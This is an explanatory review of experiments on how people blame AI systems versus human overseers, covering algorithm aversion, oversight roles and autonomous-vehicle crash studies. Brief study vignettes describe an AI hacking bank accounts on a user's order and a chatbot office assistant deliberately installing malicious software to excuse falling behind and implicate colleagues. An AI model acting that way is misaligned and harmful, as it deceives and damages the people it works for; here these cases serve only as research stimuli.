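# Public Blame for AI Errors and for Failures of Human Oversight

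## What is compared when people blame machines and overseers

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems steer cars, flag loan applications or sort patients while a person approves, monitors or corrects what they do. When this causes harm, the public has to divide the blame between the machine and its overseer, and psychologists have run experiments on how people do this since the mid-2010s. The findings seem to conflict, in large part because researchers have asked different questions and compared different things. In some experiments, people blame a machine more than a person for the same error. In others, they put most of the blame on the person working with the machine, and in a third group they blame whoever broke the rule, whether human or machine.

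In an invented case, a man walks into an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's triage AI, a program that ranks arriving patients by urgency, puts him near the bottom of the list. The nurse on duty sees the ranking but does not change it. Four hours later he dies of a treatable heart attack. This case resembles one that participants read in *In the loop, out of sync*, which named four parties who might be held responsible for the death: the AI, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it. The nurse is the overseer, and her lapse is an oversight failure, meaning that she did not catch a machine error that her role required her to catch.

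### Cause, blame, punishment and payment

The AI and the nurse both caused the death, in the sense that the man would have lived if either had got it right. Blame is the further judgement that someone is at fault, and people can separate it from causation. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about a user who told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it did. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 62 for causing the losses and 47 for blame. They rated the user 82 for causing the losses and 87 for blame.

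Ratings of blame and cause do not always differ. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked about crashes of cars with two drivers, and found so little difference between answers about blame and cause that they pooled them. This may be because neither driver was carrying out the other's orders.

Punishment depends partly on luck. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, starts from two drunk drivers who lose control on the same icy Massachusetts roads. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. The other kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison, for what seems to be equally wrong behaviour. Cushman then wrote short stories that varied whether a character expected to cause harm, wanted to cause it, and did cause it. The outcome explained 3% of the variation in how wrong people thought the act was, but 22% of the variation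 in how much they blamed the character, and judgements of punishment resembled judgements of blame. If two nurses accept the same bad ranking, and one patient dies while the other turns out to have indigestion, both nurses have made the same mistake, but only the first will face an inquiry. The death may also change what people believe she was thinking. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a "backwards inference" from the outcome of an act to the mind behind it.

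Blame is also separate from the legal duty to pay. The law can make someone pay without any moral fault, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) point out in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. Under strict liability, for example, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless, so the hospital could owe the family damages even if everybody agreed that its staff had done nothing wrong. The family might also put most of the blame on the AI but collect nothing from it, because an AI system is not a legal person in American law and cannot be a defendant, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*.

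The word "responsible" is ambiguous in a questionnaire. Lima and colleagues distinguish eight meanings, including having a task, having authority, being the cause, deserving blame and owing compensation. They tested these meanings in two experiments, each with 200 people, about bail decisions that involved an AI or a human. Participants assigned the AI and the human about the same causal responsibility, blame and liability, but they gave the human clearly more of the task of protecting defendants and of the duty to make sure it was done. Asking the same people only who was "responsible" could have produced either result.

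### The path model of blame

Many experimenters in this field take their account of blame from *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014). In its path model, people reach a judgement of blame by answering a series of questions, and each answer determines which question comes next.

People first notice that an event broke a norm. Here the breach is easy to see, because an emergency department should see the sickest patients first and this one did not. People then look for an agent who caused the event. If they find none, they may be sad or angry, but they have nobody to blame. An agent can cause an event by failing to act, so the nurse is a candidate. Malle and colleagues hold that a proper target of blame must be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, and people disagree about whether an AI qualifies. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed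 less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) cites a 2019 experiment about a military dilemma in which 72% of participants were comfortable passing moral judgement on an AI agent, but only 51% were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone.

People next consider whether the act was intentional, and what they ask after that depends on the answer. Suppose the nurse knew that the ranking was wrong and deliberately left it alone. People then want to know her reasons. They blame her little if she did it because two other patients were closer to death, but a great deal if she wanted to finish her coffee.

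In most oversight failures, though, the overseer did not intend any harm. People then ask whether she *should* have prevented the death and whether she *could* have, which Malle and colleagues call obligation and capacity. The nurse's obligation comes with her job; a cleaner who glanced at the same screen would not have had it. Her capacity depends on details such as whether the screen showed the patient's pulse and blood pressure or just a rank, whether she was watching six patients or forty, and whether she could move him up the list herself or needed a doctor's signature. If she lacked either obligation or capacity, the model predicts no blame for an unintended harm.

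The same two questions, whether it should have done better and whether it could have, are hard to answer for the AI. It has a task, but it is far from obvious that a program can have an obligation. Its ability to spot a heart attack depends on the data somebody chose to give it. When people ask who should and could have chosen better data, they are asking about the IT staff and the board, not the AI.

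To test how well the path model describes real judgements, Nguyen and colleagues turned its steps into yes-or-no questions and put them to 199 Americans, who acted as mock jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. They compared pairs of parties who had both caused the harm unintentionally. Where one party had more of the two factors (obligation and capacity) than the other, jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. Where two parties had identical answers, the model would suggest similar shares, but jurors gave shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, against 27% at random. The model is therefore good at predicting who will get more of the fault but rather poor at predicting how much. The test covered victims, users and companies, and left out the AI's own share.

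Malle and colleagues themselves call the direct evidence on obligation sparse, since most experimenters write stories in which the agent plainly had a duty to prevent the harm. This gap matters for the study of overseers, whose duties are often vague. The order of the steps is also uncertain. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, Spellman argues that people may go back and forth between blame and cause. Someone who already thinks the nurse is careless may then be quicker to see her as the cause of the death.

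### In, on and out of the loop

An overseer's ability to prevent harm depends partly on how the hospital sets up the system. *In the loop, out of sync* uses a common three-way classification. With a human *in* the loop, the AI's ranking takes effect only when the nurse approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the ranking takes effect automatically, but the nurse can change it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody controls the rankings once the hospital switches the system on.

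Research on cars uses a finer scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Up to level 2, the human driver must watch the road the whole time. From level 3, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, but at level 3 the human must take over on request.

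Both schemes classify the overseer by what she is supposed to do, whatever she does in practice. SAE International states that a driver who stops watching the road while the cruise control is on still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a nurse who approves every ranking without reading it is still in the loop. She is still obliged to check the rankings, but she may have lost most of her capacity to do so if the hospital gives her ten seconds per patient.

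### Three comparisons

"Do people blame machines more than humans?" can mean at least three things.

The comparison can be between a machine acting alone and a human acting alone. Some participants read that the AI ranked the man too low with no nurse involved, and others read that a nurse made the same mistake. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared automated cars with human drivers in this way. Peng Liu's team at Tianjin University similarly compared crashes caused by the automation with crashes caused by the driver, and asked about blame and compensation separately. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle’s automated system more than its driver*, participants assigned more blame and more compensation when the automation was at fault.

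The comparison can also be between the machine and the human within one incident. Every participant reads the original story and rates both the AI and the nurse. Carro and Lagnado's hacking study has this form, and so does the claim behind the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Some incidents of this kind have no overseer. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, distinguish cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm.

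Finally, a study can compare blame for the same human with different partners. For example, it can test whether the nurse on duty gets more blame for missing a mistake in the ranking when an AI did the ranking than when a second nurse did. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for bank lending teams in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. The human got 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI.

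These comparisons can give three different answers about a single hospital. The ratings below are made up and run from 0 to 100 for each party.

| What participants read | Blame for whoever ranked the patient | Blame for whoever failed to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| AI ranks, nobody checks | AI: 75 | – |
| Nurse ranks, nobody checks | Nurse: 65 | – |
| AI ranks, nurse on duty checks | AI: 50 | Nurse on duty: 60 |
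| Second nurse ranks, nurse on duty checks | Second nurse: 60 | Nurse on duty: 60 |

The AI working alone gets more blame than a human would (75 against 65). In the original incident, the AI gets less blame than the nurse (50 against 60). The nurse on duty gets 60 whether a human or the AI did the ranking. Any one of these results, reported accurately on its own, could appear to contradict the other two.

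The numbers are consistent because the AI's rating drops from 75 to 50 when a nurse is beside it. Such a drop is plausible, since Awad and colleagues found a smaller one in a study of cars with one human driver, one machine driver and every pairing of the two. Participants gave a machine driving by itself a rating of about 76. When the machine was the main driver and failed to avoid a pedestrian, and a human back-up driver failed to step in, they rated the machine about 60.

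The answer format also matters. Carro and Lagnado let participants rate each party on its own scale, so everyone in the story could score high. Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors divide 100 points among the parties, so any point a juror took off the AI had to go to someone else. The nurse's share could therefore rise without anyone thinking worse of her.

### What a vignette can and cannot measure

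Nearly all of these results come from vignette experiments, in which researchers give people short scenarios and record their reactions. Usually the researchers change one detail, randomly assign participants to the versions and compare the answers. In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. In one version she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, in another she does not, and the rest of the text stays the same. Any reliable difference in blame must then come from what Jenny believed. Aguinis and Bradley's *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* recommends the method because it is good at establishing causes, a strength that studies of real events usually lack.

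The weakness of these studies is that people's responses to a story may not match what they do in real life. Whiting and Ma (2020) surveyed 1,897 rural residents of three Chinese provinces about disputes over land rights, and compared what people said they would do about an imagined grievance with what people had done about real ones. Responses to the imagined cases overstated how often people turn to the law. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives some reasons to expect such gaps: stories simplify, and stated intentions seem to track behaviour better when little is at risk. People who would move a blame slider to 80 in a study may never sue a hospital, because suing is expensive.

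Researchers can sometimes check survey answers against real decisions. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared survey answers about which immigrants should get citizenship with the outcomes of real naturalisation decisions. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for blame of AI. Juries do not assign fault to an AI system because it is never a party to the case, so, as Nguyen and colleagues note, researchers cannot learn from real verdicts how much blame jurors would have given it. Awad and colleagues do cite press coverage of a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash in 2016 as a sign that the public reacts as their participants did, though this is only one crash. An unfounded rumour spread at the time that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film.

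Participants who read a vignette also know that the AI was wrong and that the nurse could have overruled it. The public rarely knows this after a real death, and people argue about both points for months. If a vignette omits how many patients the nurse had, each participant assumes a number, so two experiments with nearly the same story may measure reactions to nurses with different workloads.

Some researchers have participants act as overseers. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations and then judged their own responsibility. Gall and Stanton had 31 people guide aircraft with an artificial teammate and divide the blame after each round. These participants had made the decisions they were judging, although no real aircraft was at risk. But they were overseers judging themselves, and a grieving family may judge a nurse quite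 differently from how she judges herself.

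## How people treat a machine after they see it err

After the death in the emergency department, the hospital has to decide whether to keep its triage AI. Suppose it knows from its records that the AI misses fewer heart attacks than the nurses who used to rank patients without it. More patients would then die if the hospital dropped the AI, but many people would want to drop it anyway. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs as well as or better than a person, especially after seeing it err. There is a large body of research on this reluctance, but most of it doesn't measure blame.

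### The forecasting experiments of 2015

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. People's distrust of statistical prediction was already known. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed 20 studies in which formulas forecast better than human experts, and the experts did not believe the result. Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to know what triggers this distrust, and they suspected that it was seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

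In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well the student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same prediction from the same facts. Before the main task, three groups went through 15 practice cases and learned the right answer after each. One group saw only the model's forecasts, another made only their own, and the third did both. A control group skipped the practice.

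All participants then chose in advance whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast that came within five percentiles of the truth. The model was more accurate than people in every condition. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers.

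The largest of the five studies used the airline task and had 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, reports how many chose the model.

| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model over themselves |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

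The last row is striking because, across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model make smaller errors than they did. Even this group was less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing their own larger errors did not put people off their own forecasts.

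Vanity is probably part of the reason people avoid a model they have seen err, but not all of it. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it. They were, however, more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than earlier participants had been to choose it over their own.

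The result is more limited than its reputation suggests. In the airline study, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it over their own judgment, and 43% of those who had seen it perform, errors included, still chose it. The model was also a simple statistical formula, very different from the AI systems people use today.

### Algorithm appreciation

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

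The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The average was 0.45 for advice from the "algorithm" and 0.30 for advice from the "people". At those averages, someone who first guessed 183 pounds and was then advised 163 would lower the guess by 9 pounds for the algorithm and 6 for the people.

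Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants predicted song popularity and romantic attraction. When they asked researchers to guess the result, the researchers expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who forecast regularly, which made their forecasts less accurate.

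The two sets of experiments are compatible. Participants in the weight-guessing study never saw the algorithm fail, so they resemble the control group in the airline study, most of whom also preferred the algorithm. Logg and colleagues make this point, and object that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not find. They also point out that people discount almost everybody's advice, so someone who prefers their own forecast to an algorithm's may be overconfident rather than distrustful of algorithms.

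### The pooled evidence

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 combine the results of many earlier studies and express the preference as an effect size called *d*. This is the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. A negative *d* means that people preferred the human.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 effects from 76,142 participants and reports an average effect of *d* = −0.21. This is a slight preference for humans over AI, and many people have the opposite preference. On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, an AI adviser would score about 5 points lower than a human one. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no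 preference.

Aversion to AI has also weakened, from an average effect of about −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to about −0.12 in those published between 2020 and 2023. Judgements of the AI's competence have changed the most, and recent studies find almost no aversion there. Effects are smaller in studies closer to real life. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, which matters here because so many experiments on blame are about car crashes. However, only seven of the 440 effects came from transport.

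*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 effects from 163 studies. It finds that people prefer an AI to a human (*d* = 0.27) when they think both that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task does not need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise they prefer the human, and by a wider margin (*d* = −0.50). If one response to the AI and one to the human were drawn at random, the response to the AI would be more favorable about 58% of the time in the first case, and the response to the human about 64% of the time in the second.

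People tend to prefer an AI only when they think it more capable than a human and don't want individual treatment. For tasks that meet only the first condition, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an effect of −0.43 in a check that leaves out eight outliers. Patients might therefore accept that the triage AI is better at spotting heart attacks and still want a nurse because they feel their case is unusual. A mistake that becomes public could undermine the first condition by making the AI look less capable than a human.

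Effects vary a lot around these averages. Even for tasks that meet both conditions, the supplement's 80% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could still find mild aversion. The two meta-analyses also have conflicting results for robots. *Not all AI is created equal* reports the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. *Not all AI is created equal* includes only 13 effects for robots, so the question is open.

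### People who must act and people who watch

Participants in the forecasting experiments had money at stake, but most of the public only reads about the emergency department in the news and never has to follow the AI's advice. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that separates these two roles. People who had to decide whether to follow a recommendation preferred one from a human, while those who only evaluated the content showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but they rated an AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to act on it. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

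This is a reason not to assume that the public starts out hostile to the machine, since people who read about the case in a newspaper two hundred miles away are bystanders too. But the bystanders in that research were judging advice, which is very different from judging a death. Some readers will also not feel like bystanders. People who live near the hospital may be its next patients, so they may also be wondering whether to trust the AI with their own chest pain.

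### Asymmetrical forgiveness

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list five main causes of the reluctance:

- People want to make the choice themselves.
- They feel that some decisions, such as whether to grant bail, belong to a human.
- They believe that certain experts know things that no algorithm could use.
- They do not understand why algorithms perform well.
- They react more badly to an algorithm's error than to a human's, which Sunstein and Gaffe call "asymmetrical forgiveness".

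The first four explanations would make people reluctant to use an algorithm from the start. Only asymmetrical forgiveness directly explains why people who were happy to use the model changed their minds after watching it perform. The wish to choose for oneself also cannot explain the study with the stranger's forecasts, because those participants were handing the task over whichever option they picked.

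A popular explanation for the asymmetry is that people expect machines to be perfect. The airline study gives this some support. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. They also greatly overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right when they actually got 2. Participants who had watched the model forecast expected 15 from it, and those who had made their own forecasts expected 8 from themselves. Both estimates were roughly half as high, so on this measure experience lowered people's expectations of themselves about as much as their expectations of the model.

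Confidence in the model was lower among people who had watched it (3.34 on a five-point scale) than in the control group (3.75). Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.78 among those who had practised and 2.92 in the control group, a difference that could be chance. People apparently noticed both the model's errors and their own, but lost confidence only in the model.

Beliefs about learning may explain why. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants thought the model was better than the human forecaster at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this would expect a person to learn something from an error and a machine to keep making similar ones.

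The belief that people learn from their mistakes and machines do not is often sensible. A nurse who has missed one heart attack will probably look harder at the next man with chest pain, while a fixed formula will always give the same answer to the same data. The belief is less sensible for an AI system that its makers retrain after a failure. It was also a poor guide in the experiment, because participants got no feedback during the paid round and so had little chance to improve.

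Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that one reason people forgive humans is that they often have no alternative. A patient whose doctor got a diagnosis wrong still needs a doctor the next time they fall ill, whereas an algorithm is usually easier to give up. If this is right, some of the difference in how people treat the two should disappear where AI becomes the only service on offer. Sunstein and Gaffe also note that people who penalise humans and algorithms alike are less prone to algorithm aversion.

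### Letting people change the output

The best-known remedy is to give people some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict high-school students' scores on a maths test. All of them learned that they could use a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

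How far people could adjust the model's forecasts had little effect on whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors overall, because more of them used the model.

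People made less accurate estimates when they could adjust the model's estimates freely than when their adjustments were limited. In the second round of a third experiment, people who could make any adjustment were off by 20.3 percentiles on average, compared with 17.9 for those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles and 18.2 for those who left the model's estimates alone. Those who ignored the model were off by 24.5.

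Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, got much the same result with a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. When people could not change the model, 51% chose it, compared with 74% when they could adjust it. Showing people how the model worked made little difference. With an explanation, 64% chose it, and without one, 60% did, a gap that could easily be chance. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23, on a scale similar to *d*. Changes to the setting in which people meet the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of measures such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful.

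People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues let participants adjust forecasts from either an algorithm or an earlier participant. This raised the share who chose to use the forecasts from 46% to 69% for the algorithm and from 21% to 41% for the person. Letting people adjust forecasts seems to address a general dislike of handing over a decision completely.

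Someone who can change each forecast before it counts is a human in the loop. These experiments give institutions a reason other than catching errors to prefer such designs, which is that people are more willing to use the system. However, the person can have almost no control. If the nurse could move a patient up by only one place in the queue, she might be happier to work with the AI, but she could not have saved the man with chest pain.

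### Refusing to use a machine and blaming it

Participants in the forecasting experiments never said whose fault a bad forecast was, and the worst outcome was a lost bonus. They were deciding whom to rely on next, which requires predicting future performance. Blame concerns something that has already happened, and in the path model it depends on whether the agent should have prevented the harm and could have done so. People can stop relying on something without blaming it, as when they throw away a thermometer that reads two degrees low. They may also blame a surgeon for a botched operation and still go back to him because he is the only one in the district.

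"Forgiveness" can mean continuing to rely on someone or no longer blaming them. When Sunstein and Gaffe write that people forgive a doctor's mistake, they largely mean that patients return for more advice, which patients can do while still holding the doctor at fault.

People who distrust a machine might put more blame on the human who used it. If they think a triage AI is unreliable, they may conclude that the nurse should have known better than to accept its ranking. After a patient's death, the hospital could scrap the AI while the family put most of the blame on the nurse. Dietvorst and colleagues cite 2013 research by Shaffer and colleagues in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person.

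## The view that machines are blamed more than people for the same error

The experiments on algorithm aversion don't establish whether people also blame machines more for their errors. Other researchers have compared blame for a machine's error with blame for a human's. Most of their experiments are about car crashes, and in most of them the machine gets more blame.

### Equally bad crashes

The Tianjin results on blame and compensation come from *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2021), which reports four experiments on semi-automated cars. These cars drive themselves part of the time while a human supervises and can take over.

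One of the four had 325 participants in China, who read a mock news report about a crash that killed a pedestrian. They rated, from 1 to 10, how bad the crash made them feel, how much blame the culprit deserved, and how much the culprit had caused the death. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis on the original data. Blame averaged 7.92 when the automation had caused the crash and 7.42 when the driver had. The effect size is *d* = 0.27, where a positive number now means more blame for the machine. A randomly chosen blame rating for the automation would be higher than one for the driver about 58% of the time.

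According to the Society for Risk Analysis, participants in Liu and Du's experiments favoured more compensation when the automation, rather than a human driver, was at fault. They also judged these crashes to be more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed. *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021), an article in the trade magazine PropertyCasualty360, reports that people were more willing to shift a human driver's fault to others than to shift the automation's.

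The wording of the questions makes these results harder to interpret. In the experiment with 325 people, one group rated "the driver" and the other rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. Under the path model, a carmaker is a suitable target for blame because it has duties to the public and could have tested the car better. Someone who thinks software cannot be at fault could still give a 9 because the rating includes the company. Some of the extra blame may reflect what people think of carmakers.

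The two groups also read about different causes. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that the automation's error was a "malfunction" and the driver's was "inattentiveness". These are different errors, and it is hard to say which description sounds worse.

### Easy and difficult driving

Franklin and colleagues kept the mistakes the same and varied how hard they were to avoid. In their first study, 198 people read six crash stories with either a human driver or a self-driving car, and rated the driver's blame from 0 to 100. Some read simple versions, such as one where the car crashes into the middle of an empty roundabout. Others read versions with a complication that made the mistake harder to avoid. A second study, with 317 people and five stories, added unfamiliar situations, such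 as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

Participants blamed the machine driver more than the human driver in both complex and unfamiliar situations. The researchers had expected people to consider what each driver is good at. Computers calculate and react quickly but may struggle with situations outside their training, so the researchers expected people to blame the machine more than the human in complex situations and less in unfamiliar ones.

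Participants assigned less blame when the situation was harder. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. The reduction applied to humans and machines alike, and participants still blamed the machine more overall.

The evidence is weaker for individual situations. In the second study, the comparison for simple situations was inconclusive, and only two of the five stories showed a statistically significant difference in blame when tested separately. Franklin and colleagues concede that the gap looks small but argue that it could grow outside the laboratory. If most people are slightly inclined to blame the machine, they suggest, most journalists and neighbours will be too, and discussion could turn that slight inclination into a firm public view. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it because participants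 judged alone.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people blamed an autonomous system more than a human driver, and trusted it less, in five of six traffic incidents. The exception was an incident involving a bus, for which they blamed the human much more. The 206 participants, all in Britain, read each incident with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident and a major one. Half read that an "advanced autonomous computer system with an impeccable safety record" was driving, and half that an experienced human was.

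A follow-up experiment linked this reversal to foresight. The more a human driver could have foreseen the accident, the more harshly people judged the human relative to the machine. People seem to think humans are good at anticipating trouble, and to blame them when they fail to do so. If so, the harsher judgement of machines depends on what people think machines are good at, and Franklin and colleagues may not have included a situation that favoured the machine strongly enough.

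Results from newer experiments are also mixed. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, described drivers who used their discretion, for example by moving over to let an ambulance pass. When the manoeuvre was illegal, people blamed an automated vehicle more than a human for the same act. When it was legal, the difference in blame depended on how acute the situation was.

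### Crashes that were not the machine's fault

Perhaps the most surprising evidence for this view comes from crashes in which the driver did little or nothing wrong. In a 2020 experiment by Hong, which Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues cite, a car hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was partly at fault. People blamed the driver more when it was an AI. Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) asked Americans about accidents caused purely by bad luck, such as a falling tree. According to Chu and colleagues, they judged the driverless car's action more harmful and more intentional than a human driver's, and held the car more responsible.

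Chu and colleagues then wrote a new story of this kind for 259 people in China. On a cold and windy day, a supermarket's delivery driver swerves to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changes lane, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In the other version, a fully automated vehicle does the same. The difference in blame (*d* = 0.59) was about twice as large as in Liu and Du's experiment. The researchers also gave their stories to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were consistently harsher on the machine, but they are not evidence of how the public assigns blame.

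| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Liu and Du: automation | Liu and Du: human | Chu and colleagues: automation | Chu and colleagues: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 7.92 | 7.42 | 6.73 | 5.24 |
| Having caused the death | 7.90 | 7.22 | 6.82 | 6.08 |
| Negative feeling | 7.81 | 7.04 | 7.38 | 7.43 |

Most of the difference between the two experiments comes from how people judged the human driver. They blamed the human who swerved far less than the human who caused a crash through inattention. Blame for the machine fell by only about half as much, so bad luck apparently excused a person more than a machine.

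De Freitas and colleagues propose a reason in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023), which covers crashes where the automated vehicle was not at fault. Suppose a truck runs a red light and hits a driverless taxi. People notice that the passenger had no control of the taxi. They then imagine the passenger driving and conclude that this person would have braked or swerved in time. This leads them to think that the technology stopped the passenger from protecting themselves. People therefore hold the company that makes the automated vehicle more liable than they would hold either a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car.

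Comparing the machine with an imagined driver is unfair because nobody ever sees the imagined driver fail. When a human was driving and the truck hit them anyway, it is harder to believe that a human would have avoided the crash. Similarly, a family whose father died after an AI ranked him too low, with no nurse involved, may picture a nurse who would have noticed his grey face and forget that nurses miss heart attacks too.

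People who distrust automated vehicles are more likely to respond in this way, according to *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*. Franklin and colleagues instead found that people who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed them more, but this relationship was very weak, explaining less than 3% of the variation in blame. It also concerned crashes in which the car had made a mistake. Someone who trusts the technology may be disappointed by a real error but untroubled by a crash that a truck driver caused.

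### Blame for other machines

A patient's death in one emergency department might also make people suspicious of triage AIs in other hospitals. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues about mistakes in government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs with similar duties more than an official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials. Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference" and attribute it to people's belief that algorithms are more alike than humans are.

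Manoli and colleagues tested whether moral judgements spread in the same way. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and gets colleagues into trouble. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and nothing happens. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various bad things.

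The misconduct damaged the reputation of both groups. Ratings rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants in general. These increases did not differ to a statistically significant degree, so this study did not find a double standard.

The second study, with 684 people, did find a difference between AIs and humans. The assistant, which could be an AI or a human, was now named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". After the AI misbehaved, the rating of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61. After the human misbehaved, the rating of humans hardly changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

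This is less damning for AI than the paper's title suggests. Even after reading about the bad AI, people still thought AIs in general were less likely to behave badly than humans in general. They also rated the guilty AI slightly less harshly than the guilty human (5.17 against 5.58). Most people have far less experience of AI than of other people, so it is unsurprising that a single story of dishonesty can shift their opinion of AI further.

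After one machine causes harm, people expect the next one to fail or misbehave as well, which affects whether they will accept it. Neither line of research shows that people blame the other machines for the original harm.

### Explanations for the harsher judgement

The most common explanation for the extra blame is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so the same mistake looks worse in a machine. High expectations are also a popular explanation for algorithm aversion. The bus incident fits the idea that higher expectations lead to more blame well, because people there seem to have expected more of the human and blamed the human more.

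Franklin and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that people blame machines more because their failures are more surprising. When asked after reading the stories, participants who had read about machines said they had expected a mistake slightly more than those who had read about people. The measure was rough because participants answered only after reading about several crashes in a row.

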